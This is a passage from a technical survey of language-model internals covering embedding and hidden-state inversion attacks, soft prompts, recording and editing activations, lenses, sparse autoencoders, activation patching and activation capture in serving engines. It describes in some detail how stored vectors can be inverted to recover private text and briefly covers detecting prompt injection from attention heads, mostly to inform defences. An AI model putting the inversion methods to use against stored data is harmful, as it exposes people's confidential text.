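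Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained the same method on newer services. They used texts of only 60 to 80 characters but limited the attack to five rounds of search, with one candidate text per round, whereas the best results of Morris and colleagues in the table come from 50 rounds with several candidates.

| Study | Embedding model | Text | Exact recovery |
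| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base (open-weight) | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 92.0% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages, about 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages, about 81 tokens on average | 8.0% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | GTR-base | General instructions | 11.1% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | Mistral mistral-embed | General instructions | 18.5% |
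| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | General instructions | 24.5% |

The rate for GTR-base was 92.0% in the earlier study and 11.1% in the 2026 study, so the search settings and the choice of texts account for much of the gap. The lower 2026 figures therefore don't mean that newer embeddings are safer. With the same settings for all three models, the attacks recovered more text from the two commercial models' embeddings than from GTR-base's. The rate for text-embedding-3-small reached 47.4% on health-related instructions, though many of these follow set patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which a model can partly predict. Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack once and did not measure how much text it could recover without the vector.

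Exact recovery falls quickly as the text gets longer, and Morris and colleagues tested no text longer than 128 tokens. An inexact reconstruction can still reveal sensitive details. Vec2Text exactly recovered 26% of clinical notes cut to 32 tokens, but it recovered 89% of the full names in them, which were invented to replace the patients' real names.

One defence is to add random noise to the vectors before storing them. Morris and colleagues found a noise level that lowered search quality by about 2% but cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its original value. However, they had trained their attack on clean vectors, and they warned that an attack trained on noisy vectors might do better. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes such an attack, in which one network learns to remove the noise before another reconstructs the text.

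### Translating between embedding models

An attacker may not know which model produced a stolen set of vectors. Two models' vectors for the same passage usually have nothing visibly in common. The reconstruction attacks compared in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) all need either the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried an attack that needs neither.

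The vec2vec method takes a set of vectors from the unknown model and another set, computed from different texts, from a known model. It learns to translate between them under three requirements. Translated vectors must be indistinguishable as a group from real ones in the target space, translating a vector there and back must return the original, and the distances between the vectors of different passages must stay roughly the same.

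For passages from the same source as the training data, the translated vector was closer to the correct vector than to any other of 8,192 candidates 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. Without translation, the rate was about zero for models built on different underlying networks. For medical records, which are very unlike the training data, the rate with translation for such pairs was only 1% to 60%. The method also needs many vectors from the unknown model. In one test, accuracy was 81% with 50,000 vectors and 1% with 10,000.

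Jha and colleagues then reconstructed texts from the translated vectors of 50 emails from Enron, the failed energy company. GPT-4o judged that the reconstructions revealed some information for up to 80% of the emails, a much weaker standard than exact recovery. An email that began with a list of trades for someone called John was reconstructed as "future transactions may await John G...".

These translations do not give access to a closed chat model's internals. All the models in the experiment were embedding models, and even a perfect translation could reveal only what the text determines, not the prompt or reasoning that produced it.

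### Recovering a prompt from hidden states

A chat model's own hidden states determine the input more completely. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for standard models of this type, two different prompts almost never produce the same vector at the last token. If r(s; θ) is that vector for prompt s and weights θ, then with probability 1

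s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

The proof treats the squared distance between two different prompts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is *real-analytic*, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has probability zero of hitting. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different vectors. Developers start training from random weights, and the paper shows that the probability of landing in that set is still zero after gradient steps.

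The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and prompts up to a fixed length. It does not guarantee that the vectors are far enough apart to distinguish on a computer, so Nikolaou and colleagues also checked about 5 billion pairs of prompts on real models. They set the threshold for a collision at a distance of 0.000001 and found none. In Llama 3.1 70B, the closest two vectors were 0.005 apart after the first layer and almost 4 apart after the last.

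They also built SipIt, an algorithm that relies on the causal mask to recover the prompt. In "The bar closes at", the state at "The" depends on nothing later, so an attacker with the weights can try different tokens there until the computed state matches the stolen one. With "The" fixed, the attacker finds "bar" the same way, then each later token. SipIt uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. It also recovered all 50 of the 10-token prompts tried on Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to four bits.

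SipIt needs the weights and the states at every position of one layer. The theorem implies that the last vector alone is enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

A slower method in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) recovered between 66.9% and 97.5% of 10-token prompts on GPT-2, depending on how widely it searched. It made most of its errors on common function words and recovered content words almost perfectly. Even an attack that failed to recover the whole prompt would therefore tend to reveal names and subjects.

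Adding noise to hidden states seems to be a poor defence. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested 1,536 settings of Gaussian noise, and none left a hidden state both moderately useful and moderately private. On Mistral-7B, with noise of one carefully chosen shape, an attacker picked out the right prompt only 7% of the time, but an attacker who accounted for that shape succeeded every time.

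Anyone who stores or shares vectors should therefore protect them like the text they came from. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving stored embeddings access controls and retention limits suited to the source text. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that hidden states should fall under the same data-protection duties as the prompts. A researcher who runs confidential interviews through an open-weight model and publishes the activations at every token has in effect published the interviews. A promise to delete a user's text is also not fully kept if the embeddings or a saved key-value cache remain.

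In the auditor's sycophancy example, the activations almost certainly carry some trace of the user's stated politics, because the theorem shows that the last vector identifies the whole prompt.

### Soft prompts

A user with enough access can also put vectors into a model. A *soft prompt* is a short series of learned vectors, p₁ to p_k, placed in front of the input embeddings of the ordinary text:

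input = (p₁, …, p_k, E(x₁), …, E(x_n))

E(x) is the row of the embedding table for token x. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only the soft prompt's vectors, p₁ to p_k, to reduce the error on a set of examples. In Llama 3.3 70B, a soft prompt of 20 vectors would have 163,840 numbers to learn, while the model has 70.6 billion weights. The learned vectors usually don't match any row of the table, so no typed text can reproduce them exactly.

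Soft prompts lie between prompting and internal access. Learning them requires gradients, and using them requires an interface that accepts vectors instead of text, which rules out the ordinary chat APIs of closed models. But the user controls only the input vectors and doesn't see or set anything in the layers above. *Prefix tuning*, a slightly older method, acts deeper in the model by adding learned keys and values to the attention calculation.

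Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant introduced the simpler version at Google in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021). On small T5 models, soft prompts did worse than training all the weights, but they matched it once models had billions of parameters. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, puts that point at about 10 billion.

LoRA, rather than soft prompts, became the usual way to adapt a model. It adds small trainable matrices to the weights, and *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) credits it with a better balance of accuracy and efficiency. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes soft prompts as efficient and easy to remove, but too coarse for fine control of behaviour and still dependent on training infrastructure.

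Researchers still use soft prompts for narrower jobs. *SPADE* (2026) trains one soft prompt for human writing and one for AI writing, then checks which makes a given text more probable. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026), soft prompts made Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters safer than LoRA did at every learning rate tried. These models are very small, so the result may not hold for large ones.

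*Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) reports that soft prompts were the hardest of three methods to train and evaluate, partly because vLLM, a widely used program for running models, handled vector inputs differently from model to model. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) avoided this problem by adding the learned vectors to the embedding table as extra vocabulary entries, so that vLLM could treat them as ordinary tokens. Only someone with the weights can change the table this way, and they could also record and edit the activations directly.

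## Recording and editing activations in an open-weight model

Recording activations from a downloaded model takes about twenty lines of Python. It takes much longer to choose which of the millions of numbers to record, check that the code recorded the right ones, and interpret the unlabeled vectors.

### From choosing a model to saving the vectors

The weights have to fit in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model, with room left for the activations. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 8B takes about 16 gigabytes and runs on a good consumer card. Llama 3.3 70B takes 141 gigabytes and needs at least two data-centre GPUs of 80 gigabytes each. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes going beyond 70 billion parameters as a leap in technical complexity, because the researcher has to spread the model over several machines.

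Many researchers use much smaller models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Small models are fine for learning the method, but findings about them may not hold for large ones.

Researchers next choose where in the model to record or edit activations. They can use the residual stream after a layer to test whether some information is present at that depth, and the output of a single attention block or MLP to help find which component added it. There are few rules for choosing the layer. Jørgensen and Hansen picked layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B because it is in the second half of the model, where they expected edits to work reasonably well.

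Researchers usually use the last token position in the prompt, because only that position can draw on the whole prompt. Some average over several positions. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) averaged activations over the last 32 tokens before each action to get a steadier signal for predicting whether an AI agent was about to need a tool.

PyTorch, the software library in which most open-weight models run, divides a model into *modules*, such as a layer or the MLP inside it. A *hook* is a function that the user attaches to a module, and PyTorch calls it each time the module finishes its calculation. The function can copy the module's output or replace it. This sketch records the residual stream after one layer of Llama 3.1 8B:

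```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    name, dtype=torch.bfloat16, device_map="auto")

saved = {}
def record(module, args, output):
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    saved["h"] = h.detach().float().cpu()

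hook = model.model.layers[15].register_forward_hook(record)
inputs = tok("The bar closes at", return_tensors="pt").to(model.device)
with torch.no_grad():
    out = model(**inputs, output_hidden_states=True)
hook.remove()

assert torch.equal(saved["h"], out.hidden_states[16].float().cpu())
torch.save(saved["h"], "bar_closes_layer15.pt")
```

Python counts from zero, so `layers[15]` is the sixteenth layer. The saved array has the shape 1 × 5 × 4,096, which stands for one prompt, five tokens and the model's width. The `assert` line stops the program if the hook's copy differs from the record that Hugging Face's software keeps. That record starts with the input embeddings, so the output of `layers[15]` is at index 16.

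The file should also include the model's exact name, the list of tokens, the recording site, how layers are counted, and the precision, because without these nobody can tell later what the numbers represent.

Editing works the same way, except that the function changes the output. For example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and, at the last token, set three entries of the widened vector in one MLP to 10. The model's output changed from words like "truth" to words like "lie". Running a hook that writes back the values it received is a useful test before trying an edit, because if the logits change, the code has a bug.

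### Comparing the tools

Setting `output_hidden_states=True` in Hugging Face's transformers library is enough to read the residual stream after every layer. The sketch above uses a hook instead because hooks can also edit activations and access other parts of the model.

Plain hooks have two drawbacks. Module names differ between models, with GPT-2's layers under `transformer.h` and Llama's under `model.layers`. Hooks also give access only to a module's inputs and outputs, so a value computed inside the module, such as an attention weight, can be hard to reach. Several libraries address these problems.

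| Tool | What it reaches | Models | Effort | Version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `output_hidden_states` | Residual stream after every layer, reading only | Hugging Face language models | One setting | transformers 5.22.2 (6 Nov 2026) |
| PyTorch hooks | Input and output of any module, reading and editing | Any PyTorch model | The user looks up module names and writes and removes each hook | Part of PyTorch |
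| TransformerLens | Named points in each layer, including attention weights, reading and editing | More than 9,000 in over 50 families | Same names for every model, but loading across several GPUs was unsettled in April 2026 | 3.1.0 (undated; 3.0 is from 17 Apr 2026) |
| NNsight | Inputs, outputs and gradients of any module, and steps inside it | Any PyTorch model | Short code, which must follow the order in which the model runs | 0.8.4 (23 Nov 2026) |
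| pyvene | Chosen sites, neurons and generation steps, with edits that can include trainable parts | Any PyTorch model | The user describes each edit in a configuration that others can reuse | 0.1.8 (undated) |

TransformerLens changed the most in 2026. Neel Nanda created it after he left Anthropic's interpretability team and found little open software for studying a model's internals. Its first two versions reimplemented every supported model in their own code. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that this made new models slow to add and that any deviation from the Hugging Face version could introduce bugs. Version 3.0 instead wraps the Hugging Face model and uses a common set of names across models. Bryce Meyer, who led the work before Larson took over in February 2026, wrote in a comment on Manifund, a project-funding site, that version 2 supported about 200 models. The TransformerLens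 README now gives the number as more than 9,000.

The change can confuse people with older code. By default, the old loader rescaled and centred some weights, which alters the model's activations but leaves its next-token probabilities unchanged apart from rounding. Version 3 loads the original weights, so a vector recorded with version 2 may differ from one recorded with version 3 even though neither is wrong. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old processing.

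In NNsight, the user opens a block of code for a prompt and writes the reads and edits inside it as if the values already existed. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote the "truth" edit in three lines this way, compared with six lines using plain hooks. The library's Python Package Index (PyPI) page, *nnsight*, also shows how to get gradients and how to run the same code on larger models at a shared facility by adding `remote=True`. An add-on called nnterp gives all models the same layer names and, according to the PyPI page *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers*, checks them each time a model loads.

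In *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), an edit is an object that the user can save, share and train. Training is useful when the researcher doesn't know which direction in the residual stream to change and wants the software to search for it. PyPI's *A Library for Understanding and Improving PyTorch Models via Interventions* describes pyvene as under active development, but there is little recent evidence of this. The repository index ecosyste.ms last checked pyvene on 1 September 2025 and recorded its latest code change that same day.

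The other projects are easier to date. Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026) lists the November release of transformers, and PyPI verified NNsight's latest files on 23 November. depscope's *transformer-lens*, an undated index page, lists version 3.1.0, so there has been at least one release since Larson's announcement. For a new project, NNsight is probably the safest choice if the model is large. TransformerLens is probably the safest if the work involves individual attention heads in a model that fits on one GPU.

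### Reading a vector through the output matrix

A saved vector of 4,096 numbers has no obvious meaning. One way to read it is to treat the layer it came from as the last one and compute next-token probabilities from it:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W Norm(h))

Here W is the model's output matrix and Norm is its final normalisation. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this *logit lens* in 2020. Applying it to every layer gives a rough picture of how a prediction develops. For "The bar closes at", the top prediction might be "the" after layer 10 and "midnight" after layer 25.

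NNsight's PyPI page includes a logit lens in two lines of code, which returns "Paris" when applied to GPT-2 on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The example reads the last layer's output, so the result has to match the model's own prediction. This makes it a good test of the code to run before looking at earlier layers.

The logit lens often works poorly in early layers, where the model may represent information in a form that the output matrix can't read. A *trained lens* first translates the vector:

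trained lens(h) = softmax(W Norm(L h + b))

The matrix L and the vector b are new parameters, and the logit lens is the special case in which L leaves its input unchanged and b is zero. Training adjusts L and b to bring the lens's probabilities Q close to the model's final probabilities P, as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the sum of P log(P/Q) over the vocabulary. Since P comes from the model, training needs no labeled data.

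The matrix L has as many entries as the square of the model's width. In Llama 3.3 70B, one lens would have 67 million parameters. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, say that earlier trained lenses therefore stopped at models of 20 billion parameters, although they also cite concurrent work that reached 32 billion. Their own method, OmniLens, restricts the translation to

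L = I + (α/r) B A

where I is the identity matrix, α is a fixed scale, A has r rows and B has r columns. With r = 64, a lens for Llama 3.3 70B has about 1.06 million parameters. They trained 482 of them, six for each of the 80 layers plus two, which comes to roughly half a billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for full matrices. They also ran eight training steps on Llama 3.1 405B, enough to show that the code works at that size but not to produce a usable set of lenses.

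The small lens loses some accuracy. On GPT-2 Small, it agreed with the full lens on the most probable token 89% of the time at the last layer but only 57% at the first. Pettyjohn and colleagues also report a more basic problem, noticed earlier in work on another lens. Because training rewards a match with the model's final answer, a trained lens can "skip ahead" and give a word the model reaches only in later layers.

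A lens shows what a vector predicts but doesn't show how it affects the model, and the evidence is mixed on whether a lens helps to find the right place for an edit. Pettyjohn and colleagues experimented with questions that require a model to combine two facts. They added the difference between the activations for an explicit and an indirect wording to the residual stream. With a strong edit to the 70B model, the layer that OmniLens picked gave 82% of the largest possible gain, compared with 66% for the final layer.

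In another experiment, they looked for toxic words in the lens predictions of an 8B model and then tried to remove the toxicity by editing six kinds of site. Sites where the lens showed more toxicity tended to be worse places to edit (a rank correlation of −0.43). Editing MLP outputs reduced toxicity the most, even though the lens showed the least toxicity there. MLP inputs looked very toxic, but editing them made the text worse.

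### Splitting a vector into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of network behind the baseball edit, rebuilds an activation x from a few learned directions called *features*. Jørgensen and Hansen give the standard form:

z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which computes a strength for each feature. The second is the decoder, which adds up the features' directions (the rows of W_dec) to rebuild the activation. There are many more features than entries in x. In Gemma Scope, Google's collection for its Gemma models, σ is *JumpReLU*, which keeps a strength if it reaches that feature's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises

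loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (number of active features)

so a larger λ gives fewer active features and a less exact copy.

In a toy example with two dimensions and three features, x is (3, 1), the features point along (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and b_dec is zero. The encoder computes strengths of 2.9, 0.2 and 1.1, and each threshold is 1. JumpReLU sets the second strength to zero because it is below the threshold, and the decoder returns x̂ = (2.9, 1.1). The error x − x̂ is (0.1, −0.1).

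To set the third feature to 5, the researcher decodes the new strengths, which gives (2.9, 5), and adds the error back to get (3.0, 4.9). Adding the error back ensures that the edit only moves x along the third feature's direction. Otherwise, the edit would also remove whatever the SAE failed to capture, and any change in the model's behaviour could come from that removal. Such edits change what models write, though Jørgensen and Hansen found prompting somewhat better at introducing a topic.

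Training an SAE is expensive, so most people use a published one. The available collections include:

- Gemma Scope, whose SAEs Jørgensen and Hansen used on Gemma 2 and Tatsat and Shater on Gemma 3 27B.
- Public SAEs for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B, which Tatsat and Shater used at six layers.
- Neuronpedia, a website on which users can browse Gemma Scope features with labels such as "baseball".

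SAELens is a library for training and analysing SAEs, and the SAE functions from TransformerLens have moved there. The *sae-lens* page on piwheels lists version 6.3.0 for July 2025, and there may be later versions. An SAE works only with the model, layer and site it was trained on, so choosing a public SAE often determines all three.

The labels call for some caution because a language model usually writes them from texts in which the feature is active, and nobody has checked most of them. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They then tested the labels by editing activations. For most of the sites, they could run the whole process within a day on one data-centre GPU.

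SAE features also discard information. Tatsat and Shater report that a classifier trained directly on activations predicted an agent's need for a tool better than one trained on SAE features. They kept the SAE because people could inspect the features behind a warning. They then set the most important features to zero, but re-ran only the classifier, not the language model. As they acknowledge, this shows which features the classifier relies on but not which ones cause the model to call a tool.

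### A worked example of activation patching

*Activation patching* tests whether an activation affects an answer by copying it from one run into another. The experimenter needs two prompts with the same number of tokens, so that the positions line up. For example, the clean prompt can be "The capital of France is" and the corrupted prompt can be "The capital of Italy is". The experimenter measures the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Rome".

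On the clean prompt, the difference is 4. On the corrupted prompt it is −2, so the model prefers "Rome". The experimenter records the residual stream at "France" after layer 15 of the clean run, then runs the corrupted prompt with a hook that puts the recorded vector in the place of the one at "Italy":

```python
def patch(module, args, output):
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
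    h[:, pos] = clean[:, pos].to(h)
```

Here `clean` is the recorded grid and `pos` is 4, the country's position, counting the start marker as zero. The hook is meant for a single run over the prompt. When the model then generates text, it processes one new token at a time, so those steps have no position 4.

After patching, the difference is 2.5. The *recovery* is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closed:

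recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75

Replacing one vector, without changing any token of the corrupted prompt, switched the more probable of the two answers from "Rome" to "Paris". "Paris" is now e^2.5 ≈ 12 times as probable as "Rome". So the vector at that site affects the answer and carries information that distinguishes France from Italy.

Recoveries at different sites overlap and can add up to far more than 1, so the result doesn't mean that 75% of the model's knowledge about capitals is in layer 15. Patching the input embedding of "Italy" gives a recovery of exactly 1, because it turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one. Patching the last token after the last layer also gives 1, because the logits depend on nothing else. In some layers in between, recovery at the country falls and recovery at the last token rises, probably because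 attention is moving the information from one to the other.

Some of the recovery may also come from removing information about Italy rather than adding information about France. To check this, the experimenter can patch in the vector for "Japan". If the difference rises from −2 to 0, a third of the gap closes without any information about France, and only the rest of the 0.75 recovery is specific to France.

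The logit difference compares only "Paris" and "Rome", and a patch can favour "Paris" even when it makes the model produce nonsense, so the experimenter should also look at the most probable tokens. A high recovery shows that the vector is sufficient to change the answer in this prompt, but not that it is necessary. To test whether it is necessary, the experimenter can do the reverse and put the vector for "Italy" into the clean run. If the answer stays "Paris", the model can produce it without the original vector.

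### Common errors and their symptoms

Most mistakes in this kind of work produce plausible numbers instead of an error message.

- A chat model expects fixed markers around each turn of a conversation, which the *chat template* supplies. With the wrong template, or none, the model may continue the user's question instead of answering it, and a classifier or direction that worked elsewhere stops working. A related mistake adds the start marker twice, which shifts every position by one. Printing the list of tokens before the run reveals both.

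- Layer numbers are easy to get wrong by one, because `hidden_states[0]` holds the input embeddings while `layers[0]` is the first layer. If the vectors for "bar" at "layer 0" are identical in every sentence, they are input embeddings. In Llama models, the last entry of `hidden_states` has already gone through the final normalisation, so a logit lens that normalises it again won't match the model's output.

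- In many models, a few entries of the residual stream at the first token are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the others. Averages over a prompt then look almost the same for every text. If one entry is 1,000 at the first of five tokens, it contributes 200 to the average. Even if the other 4,095 entries are about 0.5 in size and unrelated between two prompts, the cosine similarity is about 0.98. The usual remedy is to leave out the first token. When it is the start marker, this loses nothing about the prompt, because its activations never vary.

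- Reduced precision hides small effects. The 16-bit format in the sketch can store values between 256 and 512 only in steps of 2, and converting them to 32 bits afterwards doesn't bring the lost digits back. Typical symptoms are vectors that change slightly with the number of prompts in a batch, and differences that disappear when the model runs at 32 bits. Another 16-bit format has finer steps but can't store values above 65,504, so large activations turn into infinities.

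- A researcher who tries every site and reports the best one will usually find something. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so a five-token prompt offers 480 combinations of layer, token and type of site (residual stream, attention or MLP). If none of them had any effect, a test with a 5% rate of false alarms would still flag about 24. The symptom is an effect that shrinks or vanishes on new prompts. Jørgensen and Hansen guarded against this by tuning their method on layer 32 and some of their data, and then testing it on layer 17 and on data that they had not used before.

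## Activations from very large models: serving engines, storage and shared facilities

Hooks on Hugging Face's transformers library work well for a few hundred prompts. For millions of tokens, or for a model that fills several GPUs, researchers need a *serving engine*, software such as vLLM or SGLang that runs a model for many requests at once. According to *vLLM-Lens*, an April 2026 post about a plugin of the same name, transformers runs at roughly a tenth of vLLM's speed. But the shortcuts that make engines fast also prevent ordinary hooks from reading the activations, and a large model produces far more activations than most people can store.

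### Why a fast engine is hard to observe

An engine handles a request in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt, with all the tokens in parallel, and then generates the reply one token at a time. (Engineers call the first phase "prefill", which is unrelated to prefilled replies.)

To keep the GPUs busy, the engine merges requests from many users into one batch and changes the mix at every step. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how this affects a hook used to record activations from a trillion-parameter model. The hook receives one long list of vectors from unrelated texts instead of a grid with one row per prompt. The engine also cuts long prompts into chunks, so a single document's vectors arrive in several batches. The researcher's code must match each vector to its token and text, and a mistake may mislabel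 vectors without raising an error.

When a model is too big for one GPU, the engine can split each matrix across several. Each GPU computes part of a layer's update, and the GPUs then add their parts together. A hook that runs before this addition records only part of the update. With eight GPUs, a hook that runs on all of them after the addition records the same vector eight times. Goodfire recorded activations at the end of a layer, where the residual stream is complete, so it did not have to assemble fragments.

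Attention weights are harder to get. Each head computes n × n of them for a prompt of n tokens. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so a 10,000-token prompt produces 80 × 64 × 10,000² ≈ 512 billion weights, or about 1 terabyte at two bytes each. Engines avoid storing them by using *fused attention kernels*, such as FlashAttention. These GPU programs compute a small block of weights, use it immediately to average the values, and discard it, so the full matrix is never in memory for a hook to copy. According to a post about the plugin glassbox from vLLM (2026), engines are built never to produce it.

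Ordinary hooks also conflict with *CUDA graphs*. Generating a token takes many small GPU operations, and starting each one from Python wastes time. The engine therefore records the sequence once as a graph and replays it for every later token. Python doesn't run during the replay, so it doesn't call the hook's function. Researchers who use ordinary hooks have to turn the replay off and accept slower generation.

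Finally, engines reserve most of the spare GPU memory for the key-value cache, because a larger cache lets them serve more requests at once. In Llama 3.3 70B, saving the residual stream after each of the 80 layers takes four times as much space as the cache entries for the same tokens. Saved activations therefore have to leave the GPU quickly, but a simple copy to the computer's main memory pauses the model until the copy finishes.

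### The storage sum

At 16-bit precision, the residual stream of Llama 3.3 70B needs

8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 16 KB per token per layer

16 KB × 80 layers ≈ 1.3 MB per token

1.3 MB × 1,000,000 tokens ≈ 1.3 TB per million tokens

The table assumes a million tokens divided into 2,000 passages of 500 tokens each. At Meta's average of 3.94 characters per token, the text takes about 4 MB, so the activations are more than 300,000 times as large. Researchers can reduce the storage needed by saving activations from fewer layers or for fewer tokens.

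| Saved for each passage | Total size |
| --- | --- |
| Text only | 4 MB |
| All 80 layers, every token | 1.3 TB |
| One layer, every token | 16 GB |
| All 80 layers, last token only | 2.6 GB |
| One layer, last token only | 33 MB |

A classifier that reads one vector per passage needs no special storage, even with a large model. Training a sparse autoencoder takes far more storage because it needs the vectors of very many tokens. Goodfire saved the activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, for 3 billion tokens. After compression, the files took up about 33 TB, or 11 KB per token.

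Activations can also arrive too fast to store. Goodfire's system processed 14,000 tokens per second. At that speed, Llama 3.3 70B would produce 18 GB of activations per second from all its layers, more than a typical solid-state drive can write, but only 0.23 GB per second from one layer. Someone with a trained probe can avoid storing the activations by computing the probe's score during the run and then discarding them.

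### Recording from a running engine

The main way to keep an engine fast is to separate copying an activation from moving it off the GPU. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, did this in a library called DMI-Lib, which works with both transformers and vLLM:

1. At each chosen point in the model, a GPU operation copies the activation into a reserved buffer on the same GPU. Because this step doesn't call Python, the engine can include it in the CUDA graph and replay it with everything else.
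2. A separate thread on the computer's main processor empties the buffer in batches while the model keeps running.
3. Further threads match each vector with its request and token, then write it to a database.

Yu and colleagues tested models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. In offline batches, where all requests are available from the start, recording activations at seven points in every layer increased running time by 0.4% to 6.8%. Recording the same points with ordinary PyTorch hooks increased it by 34% to 60%, and NNsight increased it by 54% to 71%. In online serving, where requests arrive at random times, saving every layer's hidden states added about 6% on average under moderate load.

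These low figures hold only while the connection between the GPU and the main processor can keep up. In one stress test, DMI-Lib recorded 325 points, including the full attention weights, while the model processed prompts. The run took roughly seven to eight times as long as normal, compared with nine times for PyTorch hooks. Users can leave some requests unrecorded when the buffer fills up, which cut the added time from 692% to 56% in another test. Skipping requests is acceptable for monitoring a sample of traffic but not for an audit that needs every token.

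DMI-Lib can't read attention scores from fused kernels unless someone modifies the kernels, so Yu and colleagues used a slower, unfused version for experiments on attention. They also found that recording queries or keys slightly changed the model's output at 16-bit precision. The hook forces the GPU to round a number that it would otherwise have kept at higher precision. Recording the residual stream left the output bit-for-bit identical.

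vLLM Hook, a plugin from IBM, gets attention weights another way. It saves the queries and keys of selected heads and recomputes the weights afterwards with the usual formula. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, use it to detect *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. If certain heads pay little attention to the original instruction, the prompt may be malicious. Their example configuration for a model with 8 billion parameters selects 41 heads and saves the query only at the last token. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, that leaves 410,000 weights to compute, instead of 100 million for every head.

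The plugin's effect on speed is uncertain. When Yu and colleagues tested an earlier version at one request per second, the first token took 152 to 252 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 34 without the plugin. That version stopped the model for each copy and prevented it from replaying CUDA graphs. Version 1, described on 4 November 2026, keeps the graphs by default. Ko and colleagues claim it slows generation only a little, but they give no measurements.

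vLLM-Lens, whose code is in a UK government repository, handles only the residual stream. Its developers generated 1,000 replies with a model of 30 billion parameters and saved one layer at every token. The plugin was about 20% slower than plain vLLM, but 8.1 times as fast as transformers with hooks and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. The developers had tuned it on the same computer cluster, which they acknowledge may favour it. It was also 10.6 times as fast as NNsight's vLLM version at the time, but a provisional test of an upcoming NNsight version found equal speed on one GPU.

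In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) used cheaper hardware, running Llama 3.1 70B on four 48 GB GPUs. They recorded the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. At each step, their system saves only the newest token's vectors. It applies the logit lens after the reply is complete, to avoid computing scores for the whole vocabulary during generation. The vectors for a 1,500-token reply occupy about 5.9 GB. The system can also add a steering vector to the activations as it generates.

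Desai and colleagues report about 20 tokens per second for the 70B model, and a speed-up of up to 41 times over an earlier logit-lens program on an 8B model. The earlier program reran the model for each layer, so much of the gain comes from avoiding that repetition. The method is plausible and the storage calculation is correct, but the speeds and steering results need independent confirmation. The caption of one speed table still contains the instruction "Replace dummy values with measured results", and the steering results list layers 35 and 62 for Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers.

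| System | Engine | Can record | Can edit | Largest model reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DMI-Lib | transformers, vLLM | Most points, but not attention scores under fused kernels | No | 14 billion parameters |
| vLLM Hook v1 | vLLM | Hidden states, queries and keys | Yes | 8 billion in the example configuration |
| vLLM-Lens | vLLM | Residual stream | Yes | 1 trillion |
| Desai and colleagues | DeepSpeed | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | Yes | 70 billion |
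| Goodfire | Modified SGLang | Residual stream | Yes | 1 trillion |

vLLM also has a limited feature of its own. The documentation of vLLM lists "Hidden State Extraction" under *speculative decoding*, a technique in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one checks them. Yu and colleagues examined such a feature in version 0.17.0 and found that it returned states only from prompt processing and was closely tied to that technique.

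### Different engines, different probabilities

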